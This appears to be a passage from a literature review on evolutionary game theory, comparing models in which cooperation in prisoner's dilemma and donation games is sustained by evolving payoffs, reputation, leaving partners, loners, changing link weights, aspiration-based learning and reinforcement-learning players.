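The result reverses for players who want to earn more than the other player, as none of the games they settled on was win-win. This case is more relevant to imitation models, where a strategy spreads because its users earn more than their neighbours. Players who wanted the highest joint payoff always ended up in win-win games. The favourable result for selfish players also weakens in larger groups, since fewer than one in a billion six-player games is win-win. Frey and Atkisson's model has no network, and its players reason about which game to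 choose.

Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, used a model closer to the rest of the literature, in which players imitate games as well as strategies. Each of the 2,500 players has its own payoff matrix, and each pair of opponents plays twice, once with each player's matrix. When a player compares itself with another, it may copy the other player's strategy, matrix or both. A noisy imitation rule determines whether it copies each one.

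In Fort's lattice model, high temptations spread along with defection. Sadekar and colleagues fixed R + T at 4 and S + P at 2, so a matrix with a high temptation has to offer a low reward for mutual cooperation. Without this restriction, everyone ended up playing whichever game had the largest total payoff.

In a well-mixed population where nobody copied payoff matrices, about half the players cooperated in the long run, whatever the starting share. When players copied matrices as well as strategies, and more than half cooperated at first, cooperation spread together with games that reward it, mostly harmony games and stag hunts. If fewer than half cooperated at first, defection spread together with prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. Both effects were stronger when players copied matrices more often.

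A majority reinforces itself. For example, when two cooperators whose matrices have R = 3 and T = 1 play one game under each matrix, each earns 3 per game, or 6 in total. A defector whose matrix has T = 3 earns 3 from such a cooperator under its own matrix but only 1 under the cooperator's, or 4 in total. So when cooperators mostly meet each other, their matrices spread with them.

Sadekar and colleagues acknowledge that needing half the population to cooperate at the start is a severe requirement. They found that networks can lower this threshold, especially when degrees are unequal and players with similar games are close together.

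Evolving payoffs can also destroy existing cooperation. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) lets both strategies and payoffs evolve in repeated games where larger benefits come with larger costs. Players come to invest more in each act of cooperation, which raises both the potential gain from mutual cooperation and the gain from defecting. Cooperation then collapses, and the average payoff can fall even as the potential payoff rises. Reward and temptation can rise together in this model, whereas in the model by Sadekar and colleagues a player can get a higher reward only by accepting a lower temptation.

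### Reputation and position

Reputation can also link past behaviour to present payoffs. *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models players with reputations between 0 and 2. Two partners with above-average reputations play a high-value game, and two with average or lower reputations play an ordinary donation game. If only one partner is above average, they play the high-value game with probability p.

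Cooperating raises a player's reputation and defecting lowers it. The change is twice as large if the partner did the opposite, so a defector loses more reputation by exploiting a cooperator than by defecting against another defector. In the high-value game, two cooperators each get their average reputation minus the cost of cooperating, c, and a defector who exploits a cooperator gets half its own reputation. For two partners with the maximum reputation of 2, that means 2 − c for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If c is below 1, a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting it. A defector also loses reputation each time it exploits a cooperator, so its gain shrinks until it drops into the ordinary game.

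Yue and colleagues simulated the model on a square lattice and a small-world network. On the lattice, cooperators and defectors coexisted for a long time. Changing the model's settings had a larger effect on the small-world network. The starting distribution of reputations affected the early rounds but had little effect on the final outcome.

Cooperation was highest when players gave reputation a large weight. This is partly built into the model, because players decide whom to copy by comparing a weighted sum of payoff and reputation, so a cooperator with a good reputation can be attractive to copy even if it earns little. The gain in cooperation therefore combines the effect of better games with a direct reward for having cooperated, which would favour cooperators even if everyone always played the same game.

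A player's payoffs can also depend on its position among players using the same strategy. Sinha, Nath and Roy (2021), in *Topology dependent payoffs can lead to escape from prisoner's dilemma*, based this idea on bacteria, whose cooperative products mostly benefit their own group. In their model, the reward for mutual cooperation grows with a player's closeness to all the other cooperators on the network. The temptation payoff grows with the share of shortest paths that pass through the defector, which is close to zero for most players. If a cooperator's closeness is 0.2, its reward rises by a factor of e^0.2, from 1 to 1.22, so it earns at least as much from another cooperator as a defector with T = 1.2 and almost no paths running through it would.

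Sinha and colleagues tested payoffs that respond to behaviour on scale-free networks of 1,024 players, in which random exchanges of position break up clusters. At a 4 per cent exchange rate, cooperation survived to some extent and did better than with constant payoffs. It was most likely to persist if it was very common at the start, because cooperators then have many others nearby.

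## Models that combine or directly compare the mechanisms

Separate models are hard to compare because they usually differ in their payoffs, networks and update rules as well as in the mechanism they study. If cooperators survive up to T = 1.8 in a model with rewiring and up to T = 1.5 in one with loners, the gap may come from these other differences. A few studies hold these other features fixed and switch one mechanism on or off, or combine two mechanisms. Most of them deal with abstention, exit or partner choice, and very few with changing payoffs.

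### Leaving a partner

Exit, or leaving a partner, resembles both abstaining and rewiring. A player who leaves gives up one partner, as a player who cuts a link does, but cannot choose the next one and may spend some time alone, like a loner. Aktipis (2004) modeled a rule of this kind, called Walk Away, in which a player stays near a partner who cooperates and moves elsewhere after the partner defects. The rule requires almost no memory. It works less well where players are sparse or defect by mistake, because leaving is then often worse for the player than forgiving. Gibbons (2016) compared Walk Away with another movement rule in the same model, and the other rule did better.

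Early studies mostly tested such rules in contests against a few chosen rivals, such as tit-for-tat, which makes it hard to tell what leaving contributes by itself. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, removed everything else. A player always cooperates or always defects, and its strategy also says whether to stay or leave after the partner cooperates and whether to stay or leave after the partner defects. This gives eight strategies. Each round has four steps:

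1. Single players form pairs at random.
2. Each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once.
3. Each player stays or leaves, depending on what its partner did. If either leaves, both become single.
4. Some players die at random, and their partners become single. Newcomers usually copy a strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff, but a few adopt a random one.

Cooperators die out if nobody can leave, or if players leave regardless of what their partner does. Leaving sustains cooperation only if it depends on the partner's behaviour, which the researchers call conditional dissociation. They also studied it in a 2010 model where players could retaliate within a partnership, and there too cooperation was sustained mainly by players who simply left defectors.

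### The pool of single players

Exit punishes defectors because anyone looking for a new partner is likely to meet a defector. Two cooperators who leave only when their partner defects stay together until one of them dies, while a defector loses such a partner after one round, so defectors are single far more often.

Let α be the share of these cooperators among single players, and suppose that the rest are defectors who also leave defectors. If two cooperators stay together for L rounds on average, the average payoffs per round are:

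defector: αT + (1 − α)P

cooperator: [αLR + (1 − α)S] / [αL + (1 − α)]

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and an expected life of 20 rounds, L is about 10. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when α is 6 or 61 per cent. Cooperators earn more between these values and less outside them, so they spread only if α starts above 6 per cent, and the population then settles at 61 per cent. At that point defectors make up 9 per cent of the population but 39 per cent of single players. Both types earn 2.82 per round, close to the 3 that universal cooperation would bring.

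In a donation game, the condition for such a mixture to exist reduces to

L > [(b + c)/(b − c)]².

The payoffs above are those of a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff, so a cooperative partnership has to last more than four rounds. If the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, it has to last more than 25 rounds.

Long lives make cooperation possible, but they do not guarantee it. Izquierdo and colleagues solved equations for a large population with these payoffs and found two thresholds, which depend on how many newcomers adopt a random strategy:

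| Newcomers with a random strategy | Expected life below which cooperation fails | Expected life above which it succeeds from any start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 rounds | 38 rounds |
| 1% | 8 rounds | 182 rounds |
| 0.1% | 8 rounds | over 1,000 rounds |

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting mixture. Random newcomers help a population escape from defection, probably because they keep supplying cooperators who leave defectors, but they lower cooperation once it is established. When the expected life is 20 rounds, the calculation without random newcomers predicts mutual cooperation in 86 per cent of games, but simulations with 400 players and 5 per cent random newcomers gave 68 per cent.

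In a variant, each single player had only a 50 per cent chance of finding a partner in each round and earned 1 while alone. Cooperation then appeared at shorter lifetimes, because defectors spend more time alone and bear most of the loss. This happened even though one might expect a delay in finding a new partner to discourage players from leaving. The income of a player without a partner also matters, as the loner's income σ does. Khodarinova and Webb found in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context* that the option to end a partnership improves the prospects of cooperation if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low.

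### The same repeated game with and without exit

The eight strategies exclude players who change their behaviour during a partnership, and such players can exploit the freedom to leave. If everyone cooperates from the first round, a newcomer can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, earning T every time. A population in which everyone cooperates from the start is therefore never stable when players can leave. Without exit, it can be stable, because a defector cannot escape its partner's retaliation.

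New partners can protect themselves by defecting at first and cooperating only afterwards. Suppose a donation game in which a pair continues with probability q after each round, unless someone leaves. A player who defects against a cooperating partner saves c, but the partner leaves. The player then has to sit through another opening round of mutual defection, which costs it b − c if the old partnership would have continued. One opening round is therefore enough if

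q(b − c) ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires q to be at least 0.5. With b = 2, one round is never enough, so partners need a longer opening phase.

The option to leave thus harms cooperation as well as helping it. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) measured the net effect by simulating the same repeated donation game with and without that option. The 100 simulated players could use strategies of any complexity, each represented as a machine that changes state in response to the partner's last action. Players knew nothing about a new partner's past.

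Cooperation was at least as high with exit as without it for every combination of b and q that Graser and colleagues tested. Averaged over all combinations with b/c between 1 and 6, it was 42 per cent higher with exit. They warn against attaching meaning to the exact figure, since capping b/c below 6 would have made it larger and capping it above 6 would have made it smaller.

One reason for the gain is that exit gives populations of defectors another route to cooperation. When everyone defects, a player who defects and leaves earns as much as anyone else, so this behaviour can spread by chance. It can then be invaded by a new type that defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates from then on if its partner has stayed too. Staying signals to each player that the other is of this type, without any information about the past. Exit also makes some cooperative populations more stable, since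 strategies that punish a partner by leaving can resist invasion better than those that punish by defecting.

Other forms of partner choice have mixed effects on cooperation. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let players choose and refuse partners based on expected payoffs. Compared with random matching, average payoffs clustered in a few separate ranges. In the human experiment in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, participants who could opt out cooperated 56 per cent of the time over 60 rounds, significantly more than in one control condition (32 per cent) but significantly less than in another (72 per cent).

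### Loners on links of changing strength

In 2009 Perc and Szolnoki noted that nobody had yet added loners to models in which the network evolves along with the strategies. Cardinot, O'Riordan and Griffith did so in *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2017), using links that change in strength. Players cannot cut a link completely or find new partners, so the model allows only a mild form of partner choice.

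The model places 10,404 players on a lattice with eight neighbours each and uses the one-parameter payoffs, with loners and their partners earning σ. Every link starts with weight 1, and a player's payoff from a partner is multiplied by the weight of their link. When the computer picks a player, three things happen:

1. The player adds up its weighted payoffs and works out the average per link.
2. It strengthens each link that pays more than this average by a fixed step and weakens each link that pays less, within set limits.
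3. It recalculates its total and compares it with that of a random neighbour. If the neighbour earns more, the player copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

The same programme can switch off loners, changing weights or both, so the four versions are directly comparable. At T = 1.9, with σ = 0.6, a step of 0.72 and weights between 0.2 and 1.8, the results were:

| | Without loners | With loners |
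|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Defectors take over | Loners take over |
| Changing weights | Defectors take over | High cooperation |

At this temptation, changing weights and loners sustained cooperation only when combined. At temptations low enough for changing weights alone to sustain cooperation, adding loners made no difference.

Payoffs at the edge of a cluster suggest why the combination works. On a straight border, a cooperator earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3T, which is 5.7 here. When the cooperator adjusts its links, it raises its five links to cooperators to 1.72 and lowers its three links to defectors to 0.28, so it earns 8.6. If all the cooperators facing the defector do this, the defector's income falls to 1.6. The defector can strengthen the same links, but that only brings its income back to 5.7.

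Changing weights therefore help established clusters of cooperators, even though defectors use the same rule. But at T = 1.9, defectors spread before many clusters have formed. Loners then displace the defectors, and the few clusters that survive spread among the loners.

The outcome depends on the size of the step. With σ = 0.6 and the same limits on the weights, loners dominated when the step was zero, all three strategies cycled when it was one-fifth of the greatest permitted change, and cooperators took over when it equalled the greatest permitted change.

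The loner's income, σ, has a similar effect. Above σ = 0.7, defectors always died out, although cooperators could take a long time to displace the loners. At temptations above 1.8, loners took over quickly when σ was between 0.45 and 0.55, and defectors rarely died out when σ was below 0.45. The initial number of loners mattered less. If σ was above 0.55, a single loner in the middle of a large cluster of defectors could save the cooperators.

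The result for loners with fixed weights probably depends partly on the copying rule. On Szabó and Hauert's lattice, with σ = 0.3 and four neighbours per player, cooperators survived alongside loners at every temptation up to 2. In the model of Cardinot and colleagues, loners took over at temptations above 1.2. This is likely due to the higher σ, the additional neighbours, and the fact that players in this model never copy someone who earns the same. A lone cooperator among loners therefore cannot start a cluster, as it can under Szabó and Hauert's noisy rule.

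### Loners and satisfied players

Some models assume that people look for something better only when they are dissatisfied. In *Effects of Dynamic-Win-Stay-Lose-Learn model with voluntary participation in social dilemma*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) gave each player an aspiration, a payoff it considers good enough. A player that earns at least this much keeps its strategy. Otherwise it compares itself with a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy under the noisy imitation rule. After each round the aspiration moves 5 per cent of the way towards the player's latest payoff. The 10,000 players sat on a lattice with four neighbours each. With σ = 0.3, a loner always earned 1.2.

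If aspirations start at or below 1.2, loners are satisfied and never change strategy, and the cooperation level mostly reflects the starting mixture. At an initial aspiration of zero, nobody changes strategy, so each strategy keeps its initial third of the population. At 0.8, the final shares were 29 per cent cooperators, 44 per cent loners and 27 per cent defectors, whatever the temptation to defect. The share of cooperators fell below a third because those who started with no cooperating neighbour and at most two loners around them stopped cooperating.

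With higher initial aspirations, cooperators and loners coexisted and defectors became rare, even at temptations near 2. Shi and colleagues attribute this to loners' aspirations falling below 1.2, after which loners are satisfied. Under the model's formula, however, the aspiration of a player who has always been a loner approaches 1.2 from above and never falls below it. A defector that starts with an aspiration of 1.6 and earns nothing for six rounds does fall below it, to 1.18, and if it then becomes a loner, it will stay satisfied. Defectors who run out of victims can therefore become permanent loners, which leaves the remaining defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit.

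The combination fails from some starting points, all tested at T = 1.6:

| Initial mixture | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 90% cooperators, 9% defectors, 1% loners | Loners die out and defectors take over |
| 9% cooperators, 90% defectors, 1% loners | Cooperators die out and loners take most of the lattice |
| 10% cooperators, 80% defectors, 10% loners, with defectors between the other two | Loners take over |
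| Same shares, with cooperators and loners mixed in five patches | Cooperators and loners coexist |

The first case is close to a test without loners, and it suggests that satisfaction-based learning does not save cooperators at this temptation when loners are absent. In the third case, loners reach the cooperators' region only after defectors have eliminated the cooperators.

### Changing the way players learn

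Small changes to a copying rule can greatly change the threshold for cooperation. On a fixed network under death–birth updating, cooperation in the donation game requires b/c > k, and the threshold rises to k + 2 if players may also keep their own strategy. Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, also let players keep their strategy, but found that this usually lowers the threshold. For a large network with k = 4, if a player gives itself the same weight as one neighbour, their formula gives a critical b/c of 3, compared with 4 when players can't keep their strategy and 6 under the k + 2 rule. This is probably because their players also collect a payoff from playing against themselves, which benefits only cooperators.

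Comparisons between mechanisms can be more robust than the thresholds. In the 2018 model of Cardinot and colleagues, for example, occasional abstention did best both when all players simultaneously copied their best neighbour and when one player at a time copied a random neighbour with noise. In the games without occasional abstention, cooperators did better under the simultaneous rule. But the rules differ in both timing and whom players copy, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

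Players who choose **best replies** to their partners' current choices ignore what their neighbours earn, which removes the basis of the loner cycle in pairwise games. At T = 1.4 and σ = 0.3, a player with three cooperating neighbours and one loner would earn 3.3 by cooperating, 4.5 by defecting and 1.2 by abstaining. Defecting earns at least as much as cooperating for any set of neighbours, so clusters and cycles cannot make cooperation worthwhile, and cooperators survive only through mistakes. In a public goods game, volunteering can still sustain cooperation under best replies, because contributing earns more than defecting in a small group.

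Partner choice and feedback payoffs can also survive best replies, provided players take the consequences of their choices into account. Fast linking can turn the dilemma into a coordination game, in which cooperating pays once enough others cooperate. When each link has its own game, with benefit b₁ after mutual cooperation and b₂ otherwise, a player does best by cooperating if the share of its partners who cooperate exceeds

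c / (b₁ − b₂).

The condition b₁ − b₂ > 2c, which applies to noisy imitation, means that cooperating is the best reply when half of a player's partners cooperate. A shortsighted player who treats its present links and games as fixed would defect in both cases.

In *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024), simulated players used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to decide both how to play and whether to stay with a partner. Many learned to leave defectors and to copy a partner's last move, and cooperative strategies came to prevail. Some also learned to stay with partners who had defected, even though this lowered their own payoff.

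Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 neural-network players on a donation game with b/c = 5. Each player saw its opponent's last move. When opponents were drawn at random from a player's neighbours, players cooperated more on sparse networks and on networks with long distances between players. On random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparse networks help here for a different reason than under imitation. A learner with few neighbours meets the same ones repeatedly, so it has time to learn that cooperating with a partner who retaliates earns a higher payoff.

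When players could choose their opponents from the whole population, mutual cooperation spread within 50,000 rounds and lasted. Son and colleagues tested partner choice only on a network linking everyone, so they did not compare it with random matching on each type of network. But their densest random networks, which were almost complete and had no partner choice, ended in defection, so partner choice probably had a large effect.

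Letting players also recognise individual opponents did not always help. Mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent if they saw only the last move, but exceeded 50 per cent if they saw the last five or ten. A popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate separately against each defector among its many opponents, while a defector only has to learn to exploit the one opponent it picks.

These comparisons largely leave out payoff feedback. No study seems to add abstention or partner choice to a game with feedback payoffs and also run each mechanism alone on the same network with the same update rule. No study seems to compare loners, rewiring and feedback payoffs under best replies, aspirations or reinforcement learning.
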